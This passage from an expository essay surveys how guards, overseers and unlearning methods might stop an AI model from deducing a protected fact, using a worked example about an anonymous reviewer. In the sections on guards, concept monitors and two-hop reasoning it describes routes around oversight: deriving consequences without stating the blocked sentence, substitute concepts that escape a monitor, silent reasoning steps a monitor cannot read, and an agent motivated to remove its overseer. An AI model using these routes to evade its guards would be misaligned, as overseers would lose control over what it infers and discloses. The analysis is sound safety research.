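A guard that always answers correctly therefore also decides which sentences are tautologies. Pudlak (1998) notes in *The Lengths of Proofs* that this problem is coNP-complete. The guard's problem is no harder, because a single assignment is enough to show that a candidate does not imply f. Testing whether a candidate implies f is therefore coNP-complete, and so is testing whether it is equivalent to f. The same argument works with the seven conditionals in the background if θ uses new letters.

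The review has only 256 possible assignments, but a hundred letters would give about 10³⁰. Good programs often solve large problems without checking every assignment, but a method that is fast in every case exists only if P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, wrote on 25 November that nobody had proved it. Two days earlier, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls the analogue a long-standing "warmup" for the P versus NP question, which it does not settle.

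### When no algorithm can decide

A more realistic assistant would need first-order logic to state relations such as "x wrote y" and general claims about everyone. No algorithm can then do the guard's job if three conditions hold:

- The forbidden sentence F is a simple fact, such as "Dana wrote the review".
- The language has at least one other relation between two things, such as "cites".
- The assistant may put forward any sentence of the language, and the guard must always give the right answer.

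The proof is the same as before. Let θ be any sentence that does not use the word "wrote". Then F∨¬θ implies F exactly when θ is a logical truth. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide which first-order sentences are logical truths. This holds even for sentences that use only one relation between two things.

The guard can still catch every forbidden sentence eventually. If a candidate implies F, a proof exists, and a guard that checks all possible proofs in order of length will find it. But the search may never end if the candidate does not imply F. Pudlak points out that no computable function bounds how long the proof of a given first-order sentence may be, so the guard can't compute a point at which it is safe to stop.

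If the designer sets a time limit, the guard must either allow undecided sentences, which lets some forbidden ones through, or block them, which stops some harmless ones. Without a time limit, the guard never decides some sentences. The designer cannot correct all the guard's mistakes one at a time, because a guard that always answers makes infinitely many. If it made only finitely many, a table of corrections would turn it into the algorithm that Church and Turing ruled out.

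An algorithm can decide implication in a weaker language where every predicate applies to one thing at a time, as "works in Lisbon" does. Implication is also decidable if the only people and documents are those on a fixed list, since a statement about everyone then becomes a long conjunction and the problem is propositional again.

The impossibility result also concerns guards that must be right about every sentence. A similar result, Rice's theorem, rules out any general method for telling from a program's text how its outputs depend on its inputs. *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016) suggests that the theorem may be "mostly false" in practice, because it may be possible to work out most of what most programs do. That would help a designer less if the assistant keeps trying variations until one gets past the guard than if it puts forward ordinary sentences.

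### Where the guard keeps f

The guard needs a record of what to block. If that record contains the sentence "the author is Dana", anyone who reads it learns which conclusion the designer wanted to prevent. The reader can also guess that the sentence is true, even though the record does not assert it, because a designer would have little reason to forbid a false one. Putting the guard outside the assistant keeps the record out of the assistant's reasoning, but the system as a whole still contains it.

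The designer could instead store a hash of the sentence, a code that nobody can directly turn back into the original. But a hash matches only one exact wording, so the guard could no longer test implication. Anyone with the staff list could also hash "the author is X" for each employee and see which one matched.

Another option is to forbid a broader class of sentences, such as any that identify the author, whoever that is. This rule avoids singling out Dana, but it also blocks the names of authors who signed their reviews and don't mind being identified. It must cover descriptions such as "the Lisbon employee with data access", so the guard has to look up how many employees fit. Here exactly one does, which means the guard has itself identified Dana. A cruder rule against any statement about the author would need no lookup, but, like excluding the author as a topic, it would block the assistant's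 reasons for v.

Specifying what to block is even harder when the designer did not choose the agent's concepts. *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022) considers an observer who watches a mind for signs of a particular concept. The mind may have a second concept that serves some of the same purposes but has no visible connection to the first. For example, it could plan how to move objects with the shape and density of coffee cups without using its concept of a coffee cup. Checking how much information two concepts share might expose an exact copy, but a substitute may be partial, spread across many skills, or put together only when needed. The essay also argues that punishing a mind for thinking about something tends to produce such substitutes, because the mind keeps looking for other ways to understand it. In the review example, an assistant could send its reply to employee number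 4471 without forming the sentence "the author is Dana".

### Limiting logical information

One proposal avoids comparing sentences or concepts, and instead measures how much a result would help someone predict the protected answer. TsviBT starts with a *predictor* P, a program that assigns probabilities to the outputs of computations. Let K be the list of outputs known so far, and let P(Y|K) be the predictor's probabilities for the output of some computation Y. If another computation X turns out to have output x, this result is informative about Y to the extent that

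P(Y | K ∪ {X = x}) differs from P(Y | K).

This *logical information* differs from ordinary information. In TsviBT's example, X and Y are unrelated, difficult computations that each output 0 or 1, and Z outputs 1 exactly when X and Y differ. The predictor gives each output probability ½. In ordinary information theory, learning Y gives no information about Z, because X is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after learning Y, a predictor with limited time can spend all of it on X, and may become, say, 80% confident of the right answer for Z.

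In the proposal, an overseer uses such a predictor to control what an agent computes. The agent asks permission before it runs a computation, and the overseer refuses if the result would make P's predictions about a protected subject much more accurate. Approved results go into K, where the agent can use them. In the main example, a person approves or rejects the agent's plans for curing cancer. The agent should be able to think freely about cancer but not learn to predict the person, because it could then manipulate them. The safety argument assumes that P can use K to predict the person at least as well as the agent can. Since the overseer has kept P uncertain about the person, the agent should be uncertain too.

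In the review example, the protected question is who wrote the review. Suppose the company has 200 employees, 40 of them in Lisbon, and P initially assigns each employee a probability of 1/200 of having written it. Learning r raises this to 1/40 for those in Lisbon, and learning s as well leaves only Dana as a possible author. An overseer could use these probabilities to allow r and then refuse s, without checking whether either contains the sentence f.

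TsviBT does not think the proposal works. If the predictor can already work out the protected answer, no result reduces its uncertainty, so the overseer approves everything. This is a serious problem for the review because Dana's name is only four steps from the base. A weaker predictor would help only for a while, because P needs more time to read K as K grows, and with that time it may be able to compute the protected answer. Results that revealed nothing when the overseer approved them may also become revealing later.

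The overseer's refusals also leak information, since the agent learns from them which computations bear on the protected subject. The agent may also learn a forbidden result by observation, for instance by seeing a computer that has already run the calculation. The overseer may even have to carry out a computation in order to judge it. TsviBT imagines an overseer meant to prevent simulations of suffering people. It checks a proposed program by thinking through what the program would do, and so causes the suffering itself.

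The overseer may also protect the wrong quantity, such as total uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the person approving plans answers "yes", or "no" with a reason. At first, P gives probability ½ to "yes" and ½ to "no" with one reason, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A new result then shows that the answer will be "no" but leaves four reasons equally likely, which is 2 bits. Total uncertainty has doubled, although the agent now knows the person will reject the plan.

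A stricter overseer would leave the agent with little useful work, because even a better method for inverting matrices could help with predicting people as well as with cancer research. More fundamentally, finding a plan that the person would approve gives information about what the person approves, so an agent that could learn nothing about this could not look for such a plan.

Other failures require a very capable agent. An approved computation might be an intelligent agent that searches for mistakes in P's predictions. The original agent would have a reason to get rid of its overseer, and it might do great damage without modelling anyone. These failures matter less for a program that handles reviews, but the earlier ones still apply to it.

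### Should safety depend on ignorance?

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI's safety should not depend on guesses about what it cannot find out or do. The *Omni Test* requires an advanced AI to remain harmless, or at least fail safely, even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. The test applies even if this scenario is unlikely. Similarly, if NASA discovered that a rocket would explode whenever four planets lined up, its engineers would fix the program even if no alignment were due for a century.

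By this standard, an assistant is faulty if it would misuse Dana's name after learning it, and a guard only hides that fault. A better assistant could know the name, treat the review fairly and keep the name confidential. The test is less helpful if, as some philosophers hold, the inference itself violates Dana's privacy. Having f at all is then the harm, and good behaviour afterwards does not undo it.

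Yudkowsky allows barriers as a second line of defence. For example, engineers might design an AI that does not want unapproved contact with the outside world, and also put its hardware in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. But they should first make the AI safe on the assumption that all such barriers will fail.

In the comments on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, one reader questions whether a system of many parts must stay safe even if only one part becomes omniscient. The reader finds this requirement ambitious and doubts that such large gaps in ability would arise undetected. The reply is that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or shut down. A guard and the assistant it checks are two such parts. If the assistant finds implications that the guard does not have time to find, it can get a forbidden conclusion past the guard.

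*Thoughts on Human Models*, which discusses AI systems that know little about human psychology and preferences, gives a reason to value even an incomplete barrier. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of an AI's goal, so that it pursued the opposite of what was intended, the result would probably be less terrible for a goal about puzzles than for one about people. Ignorance of people also makes the AI's work easier to check. A plan for a city's transport system that looks good to us is more likely to be good if the AI did not know what would impress us. Both benefits are matters of degree, so keeping most of the information out should help even if some gets in. The essay acknowledges that some will get in, because even abstract puzzles carry information about the people who set them, and that such a system may be hard to use well.

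This argument supports withholding premises more than using a guard. An AI that knows little about people would still have a lot to learn if one safeguard failed. The assistant already has all nine base sentences, so a single mistake by the guard could let it derive f.

### Proofs without lemmas

Even a perfect guard may slow the assistant down, because a sentence it blocks might have been useful as a *lemma*, a statement that a reasoner proves once and then uses to prove other things. The *cut rule* in proof theory represents this use. (It is unrelated to the cuts that remove sentences from a base.) In its simplest form, if a set of premises Γ implies a lemma L, and L implies C, then Γ implies C. L does not appear in the result. Pudlak notes that modus ponens is essentially a special case.

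In 1935, Gerhard Gentzen proved that every theorem of first-order logic that can be proved with the cut rule, which lets a proof use lemmas, can also be proved without it. But the proof without it may be much longer. Suppose a proof has thirty lemmas, and the proof of each one uses the previous lemma twice. If we repeat a lemma's proof wherever we need it, instead of proving each lemma once, the first lemma's proof appears 2²⁹ times, or more than 500 million. A cleverer proof can sometimes avoid this repetition, but not always. According to *Basic Proof Theory* (2000), there are series of propositional theorems whose proofs grow linearly with the cut rule and at least exponentially without it.

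First-order proofs can grow much faster still. *Lower bounds on Herbrand's theorem* (Statman, 1979) and *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1979) show that no fixed number of nested exponentials limits the growth. Orevkov constructed a series of formulas whose proofs with the cut rule grow only linearly. The sixth formula has a proof of 253 lines, but resolution, a standard method in automated theorem proving, needs at least 10¹⁹²⁰⁰ clauses to prove it.

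A similar construction in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) shows where this growth comes from. Let I be a property of whole numbers. Besides the ordinary laws of arithmetic, we assume only that 0 has I and that if x has I, so does x+1. The task is to prove that a very large number N has I.

Without lemmas that contain quantifiers ("for every" or "there is"), the proof needs a separate step for each number from 0 to N−1. If it skipped the step from n to n+1, we could interpret I as true of 0, 1, …, n and false of every larger number. Every assumption the proof used would then be true, but I would be false of N, so the proof could not be correct.

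Quantified lemmas make much larger jumps possible. Let I₀ be I, and define a series of stronger properties:

Iₖ₊₁(x) means: for every y, if Iₖ(y), then Iₖ(y + 2ˣ).

In words, x has the new property if adding 2ˣ to a number never takes it out of the previous one. Each new property holds of 0, because adding 2⁰ is adding 1. It also passes from x to x+1, because adding 2ˣ⁺¹ is the same as adding 2ˣ twice. Finally, since 0 has Iₖ, any x with Iₖ₊₁ gives us a number 2ˣ with Iₖ. Starting from I₅(0), we therefore get

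I₄(1), I₃(2), I₂(4), I₁(16), I₀(65,536).

Five levels of lemmas thus prove that 65,536 has property I. A sixth level reaches 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits, and a proof without quantified lemmas would need at least 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps. Each new level raises 2 to the power of the previous result, so logicians call this growth a tower of exponentials. If we write the formulas economically, the length of the proof with lemmas grows only polynomially with the number of levels.

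The height of the tower depends on the *depth* of the lemmas, meaning how many layers of connectives and quantifiers they contain. Orevkov's construction gave a tower about a quarter as high as the depth of the deepest lemma, and later work raised this to about half. Buss proved that the tower can be almost as high as that depth, close to the known upper limit. If all the lemmas in a proof are shallow, removing them cannot produce a tall tower.

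### Avoiding one lemma

These theorems compare proofs that use quantified lemmas with proofs that use none. A guard blocks f and the sentences that imply it but leaves every other lemma available, so the theorems do not show how much a guard lengthens proofs.

Avoiding f may take very little extra work. Suppose the base also contained ten rules of the form f→m, each giving a different harmless fact about Dana's department. An assistant that is allowed to derive f does so in four steps and then applies modus ponens ten times, for a total of 14 steps. If a guard blocks only sentences that imply f by themselves, the assistant can still derive r∧s in three steps. For each of the ten facts, it can then combine r∧s→f with f→m to get r∧s→m, and apply modus ponens. This takes 23 steps, and f never appears on a line of its own. The assistant needs only nine more steps because it can still use all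 the information in f.

Blocking a general lemma can lengthen a proof much more, depending on what else the guard blocks. Suppose we want to prove that 1,000,000 has the property I. We could first prove the lemma "if x has I, so does x+1,000", which takes about 1,000 steps, and then use it 1,000 times. If a guard blocks this lemma and everything that implies it, it also blocks the corresponding lemma for 500, because two jumps of 500 make a jump of 1,000. But the lemma for 999 does not imply the one for 1,000, so the guard allows it, and the proof still takes only about 2,000 steps. If the guard blocked every lemma of this kind and we had no other quantified lemma to use, the proof would need a million steps.

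## Experiments with language models that should not be able to deduce a fact

The designer of the review assistant can read all nine base sentences and delete any of them. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, stores what it learned in billions of numerical *weights* rather than in a list of sentences. To remove a fact, a designer has to change the weights and then test what the model still answers.

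*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer contains a given fact. Training a new model without the fact would be cleaner but usually costs too much. Most methods instead continue training the existing model until the old answer becomes unlikely, sometimes while also training it on facts it should keep.

### Removing a fact and whatever implies it

An unlearned fact may still follow from facts the model has kept. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. A model that unlearns this fact may still retain the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Under the paper's rules about families, these two facts imply that Wyatt is Camila's child.

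Wu and colleagues call such unlearning *superficial*, and they define a stricter kind. Let K be the set of facts the model holds, R a set of rules connecting them, and Ω(K, R) the deductive closure of K under those rules. A method that removes the facts U *deeply unlearns* a target k if

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R).

The set U is a *minimal deep unlearning set* if no smaller part of it would be enough. It is therefore a minimal cut, except that the designer can remove only facts, not rules.

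Suppose a model holds all eight letters of the review example as separate facts, and the seven conditionals are the rules. There are two minimal deep unlearning sets, {f, p, r, u} and {f, q, s, t}. Removing them leaves the same letters as the two optimal censors do. Deep unlearning cannot make the harmless cut, which deletes the two rules about Dana.

*Recall* measures the share of a minimal deep unlearning set that a method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. *Accuracy* measures the share of all other facts that the model still answers correctly. If recall is below 1, the target still follows from the remaining facts, because blocking it would require removing every fact in some minimal set.

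For their 2024 test, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people and wrote 400 facts about their family relationships and 300 about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They added 48 rules about families, trained four language models on the facts, and then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. The models were small by current standards, with between 1.3 and 8 billion weights. The four unlearning methods were:

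- *gradient ascent*, which reverses ordinary training to make the target less likely;
- *negative preference optimization*, which also lowers the target's likelihood but limits how far the model can drift from the original;
- *task vectors*, which overtrain a copy of the model on the target and subtract the resulting change from the original weights;
- *Who's Harry Potter*, which uses a similar overtrained copy to adjust the probability of each next word.

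No method averaged 0.8 on both recall and the share of other facts kept. Among results with a recall of at least 0.8, the best was gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which kept 77% of the other facts when removing a single fact. When a method had to keep at least 80% of the other facts, the best recall was 0.75. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, but deep unlearning sometimes required removing more than ten facts. The losses were mainly among other family facts, which are closest to the target.

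The test concerns two of the four conditions for selective non-inference: omission, and distance for any number of steps. It does not require the model to retain the facts in the cut, and accuracy measures how well the model retains the rest. But it checks the model's facts one at a time, without having the model try to deduce the target from them.

### Cutting the routes inside a model

In the 2024 test, the unlearning methods received only the target and had no information about which other facts supported it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, look for those facts first. Their method, from September 2026, works in three stages:

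1. Starting from the target's subject, it asks the model for related facts and collects the names in the answer. It adds names that it can decode from the model's internal layers but that the model did not mention. It asks the model how each one is related to the subject, and repeats this until a chain of facts reaches the target's object.
2. A language model judges whether the facts in each chain together imply the target. The method discards chains that fail, along with facts that the original model does not reliably answer.
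3. Each remaining fact gets a cost equal to the model's confidence in it. The method finds the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain, called a *minimum cut*, and unlearns those facts together with the target.

Finding a minimum cut is hard for arbitrary kernels, but standard algorithms do it quickly here because every chain has the same two endpoints.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using family relationships from the Harry Potter novels. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still retain the fact that Arthur is the father of both, which gives it a route to the lost fact. They targeted the 100 facts with the most supporting routes. The main score averages how far unlearning weakened each route, and a score of 1 means every route now contains a fact the model gets wrong. The table gives the results for negative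 preference optimization with rehearsal, one of five unlearning methods in the study.

| Model | What they removed | Facts removed | Routes weakened | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cuts | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all support found | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
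| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cuts | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all support found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |

Before unlearning, the reasoning scores were 0.900 for Qwen and 0.814 for Gemma. The minimum cut achieves much of the effect of removing all the support and damages nearby facts far less. Across the five methods, the minimum cut scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on Qwen but only between 0.49 and 0.70 on Gemma. General knowledge hardly changed in either model.

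Part of the effect on Qwen has little to do with cutting routes of deduction. With the other four methods, removing only the targets, and not the supporting facts, already scored about 0.8. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the cut with superficial unlearning on the same number of training examples. The cut still scored higher with every method, by 0.03 to 0.17, but it changed more of the nearby answers.

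The method can cut only the chains it finds. It found 1,376 valid chains in Gemma, compared with 2,794 in a reference graph built from the novels. For Qwen, the figures were 2,618 and 3,197. It found no valid chains for 7% of the targets on Gemma and 4% on Qwen. The average score on Qwen fell from 0.99 to 0.92 and then 0.73 as the number of targets rose from 50 to 100 and then 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that missed chains for the added targets may partly explain this drop.

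An average also doesn't show whether any single route is intact, and one intact route is enough to derive the target. The search evaluates each chain separately, so it would miss the argument in the review example. One chain leads from the author to Lisbon to Dana, and another from the author to the dataset to Dana. Neither chain alone identifies Dana, because other people work in Lisbon and others may have had access to the data. The method would discard both chains, even though together they identify her.

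Here too, the designer gives up retention for the facts in the cut. The route score is relevant to distance. The reasoning score, based on 27 general tasks, is a rough check that the model can still reason about other subjects.

### Asking for a removed fact indirectly

A model may fail a direct question about a fact but still use the fact to answer another question. Qian, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark to test for this in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (August 2026). One question is on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship. The question doesn't mention France, so a model that has really lost the fact that he was a French citizen should not be able to deduce the answer, Europe, from that fact.

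The benchmark has six kinds of reasoning path. The table shows the percentage fall in Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy after unlearning with either task vectors or *attention shifting*, which makes a model attend less to the key words of a forgotten fact. In the formulas, ⊢ means "therefore".

| Path | Formula | Task vectors | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | none | 59.0 | 5.8 |
| Chaining | A→B, B→C ⊢ A→C | 63.5 | −16.3 |
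| Modus ponens | A→B, A ⊢ B | 52.7 | −54.8 |
| Two names for one thing | x=y, A(x) ⊢ A(y) | 39.8 | 61.5 |
| Combining conditions | x∈A, x∈B ⊢ x∈A∩B | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| Elimination | A∨B, ¬A ⊢ B | 34.9 | 71.0 |
| Modus tollens | A→B, ¬B ⊢ ¬A | 27.6 | −43.9 |

Unlearning with task vectors seems to have worked fairly well when tested with chained questions, but the modus tollens and elimination questions show that the model can still use much of the knowledge. Negative figures mean that the model became more accurate. A rise of 54.8% is possible only if the original model answered fewer than two-thirds of those questions correctly, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to the forgotten facts.

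Qian and colleagues found no method that removed facts thoroughly without harming the model's reasoning. On one set of facts, the most thorough method reduced accuracy by 93% but also halved the model's score on a general reasoning test. Their benchmark is a stricter test of omission than a direct question, because it checks whether the model can still use the fact it was supposed to lose, but it does not directly test distance. The model may also reach a correct answer in another way, such as by separately remembering that Louis Joseph was European.

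### Guarding written reasoning

*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a fact the model is supposed to forget may appear in those steps even if the answer leaves it out. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a small classifier that checks each sentence the model writes, together with the question and up to two earlier sentences. When the classifier detects a leak, the system deletes the text from that sentence onward, inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards a refusal, and lets the model continue.

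In the October 2026 experiments, two reasoning models had learned biographies of invented authors, and the system had to hide facts about 1%, 5% or 10% of those authors. With the Llama-based model, no final answer revealed a hidden fact, and the written reasoning scored between 0.977 and 1.000 for forgetting. A combined measure of other abilities fell from 0.787 to 0.771 at worst. R²MU, an earlier method that changes the weights, also kept hidden facts out of every final answer, but 95% to 100% of its responses to questions about hidden authors were incoherent.

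Maccoby and Wang also wrote indirect questions, each combining about three of the original questions. The final answers still revealed nothing, and the lowest score for the written reasoning was 0.921.

Retention holds in this design because the weights do not change. But the model also keeps the hidden facts, so omission holds only for the text left after the guard's deletions. In the experiments, the model wrote a leaking sentence in response to every question about a hidden author, and the guard deleted it. Maccoby and Wang acknowledge that leaks spread over several sentences may be harder to catch. In the review example, one sentence might say that the author works in Lisbon, and a much later one might say that the author had access to the data.

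### Deriving a lost result again

All these experiments try to prevent a model from recovering a fact. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed using the same methods to test whether a model can discover something, but ran no experiment. The test would remove a scientific result along with its *forget-closure*, which includes paraphrases, supporting lemmas and chains of facts that lead to it. The model would then get only permitted axioms and tools, and an independent checker would decide whether it had derived the result again.

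Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) have since run a version of it in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They removed 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths in a network, one at a time from three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. To remove an algorithm, they trained the model to stop disclosing information about it. They did not try to remove the supporting knowledge, so this was not the full forget-closure that Yang had in mind. They then gave the model a programming problem that needed the algorithm, along with a Python interpreter and feedback on failed attempts.

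Without hints, the three models between them recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. Gemma-4-12B recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 88% of attempts. With step-by-step hints, two of the three models recovered all 20 at least once.

This is the most direct test of distance, because the model keeps most of its premises and has a reason to derive the missing result. Distance clearly failed to prevent the derivation of the 11 recovered algorithms, unless the models partly remembered them. Zhao and colleagues accept that unlearning may not have removed everything. None of the six algorithms with the highest difficulty ratings was recovered without hints, so what stayed underived depended largely on difficulty, which the designer did not control. The nine failures therefore do not show selective non-inference either.

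In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues prevented four models from writing words associated with an algorithm's name, without changing the models' weights. This resembles removing a letter from an awareness set. The average success rate fell by 23 percentage points, but the share of algorithms that a model could solve at least once fell only from 98.8% to 92.5%. The models could usually still reach the same content in other words, though less reliably.

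### Facts that models fail to combine

Other research has found almost the opposite problem, which is that language models often fail to combine two facts they hold, even when nobody has tried to prevent it. Researchers study this with *two-hop questions*, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", which the model must answer immediately, without writing any intermediate steps.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They did no better than chance on questions such as where Russ's spouse was born, even though their training included hundreds of worked examples about other couples.

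The result is similar but milder for real facts. In *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Llama3-8B answered 609 two-hop questions correctly and 420 incorrectly, although it could answer both parts of each question separately. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of 37% to 64% on such questions for three larger models, and at most 12% when the answer required four facts. When the prompt stated the necessary facts, the same models answered every two-hop question correctly.

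More capable models do better, though not consistently. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models, with 8 billion weights and trained on a trillion words or word fragments, reached about 50%, although every model scored at least 99% on the single facts.

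Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, explain how this can happen. A model processes its input through a series of layers. In the small model they trained, the lower layers identified the intermediate item, such as Russ's spouse, and the upper layers then had to look up a fact about it. But when that second fact had appeared in training only on its own, the lower layers had always done the lookup, and the upper layers had learned only to turn the result into an answer. Running the input through the same layers twice largely solved the problem.

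That remedy may depend on how the model is trained. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built models that also pass through their layers twice. When trained to predict only the answers, two of three versions answered two-hop questions about unfamiliar intermediate items almost perfectly. When the models were trained to predict every word, as language models normally are, their accuracy rose and then declined, although they still recalled both facts.

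### Inability or selective non-inference?

These results satisfy part of the definition of selective non-inference. The model keeps both premises, so retention holds, and it does not produce the conclusion, so omission holds for an immediate answer. But region reasoning fails, because the model misses harmless two-hop conclusions for the same reason it misses others. A model that held the review's base in its weights would have as much trouble deriving v as f. This inability resembles a limit on the number of steps.

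One finding suggests that a designer could make the failure more selective. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on data in which some people appeared in examples that combined facts and others appeared only in single facts. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions about the first group but never about the second, even with 97% accuracy on single facts.

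A designer could therefore keep Dana out of every combined example and include everyone else. Karmim and colleagues treat the effect as a fault to repair. It would be a crude safeguard because it selects by person, so the model would also miss harmless two-step conclusions about Dana.

Distance would probably also fail once a model can reason in writing. All four models in the study by Balesni and colleagues answered most of the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. After a model writes that Russ is married to Hay, it only has to recall where Hay was born. Each written line becomes a premise for the next, as in the collapse argument, so the model can reach a conclusion that it could not reach immediately. Written reasoning also restores the harmless conclusions, so a designer cannot use it to restore v without restoring f.

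Balesni and colleagues wanted to know whether models *need* to write out their reasoning steps, because a monitor can read only the written ones. The same question matters for a guard. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model able to combine two facts silently could, in principle, reason twice as far with each written step. Such a model might write that the review's author works in Lisbon, then that the author had access to the data, and then Dana's name. It would never write r∧s, so the guard could not block that sentence. The guard could still delete the name, but only after the model had derived it.
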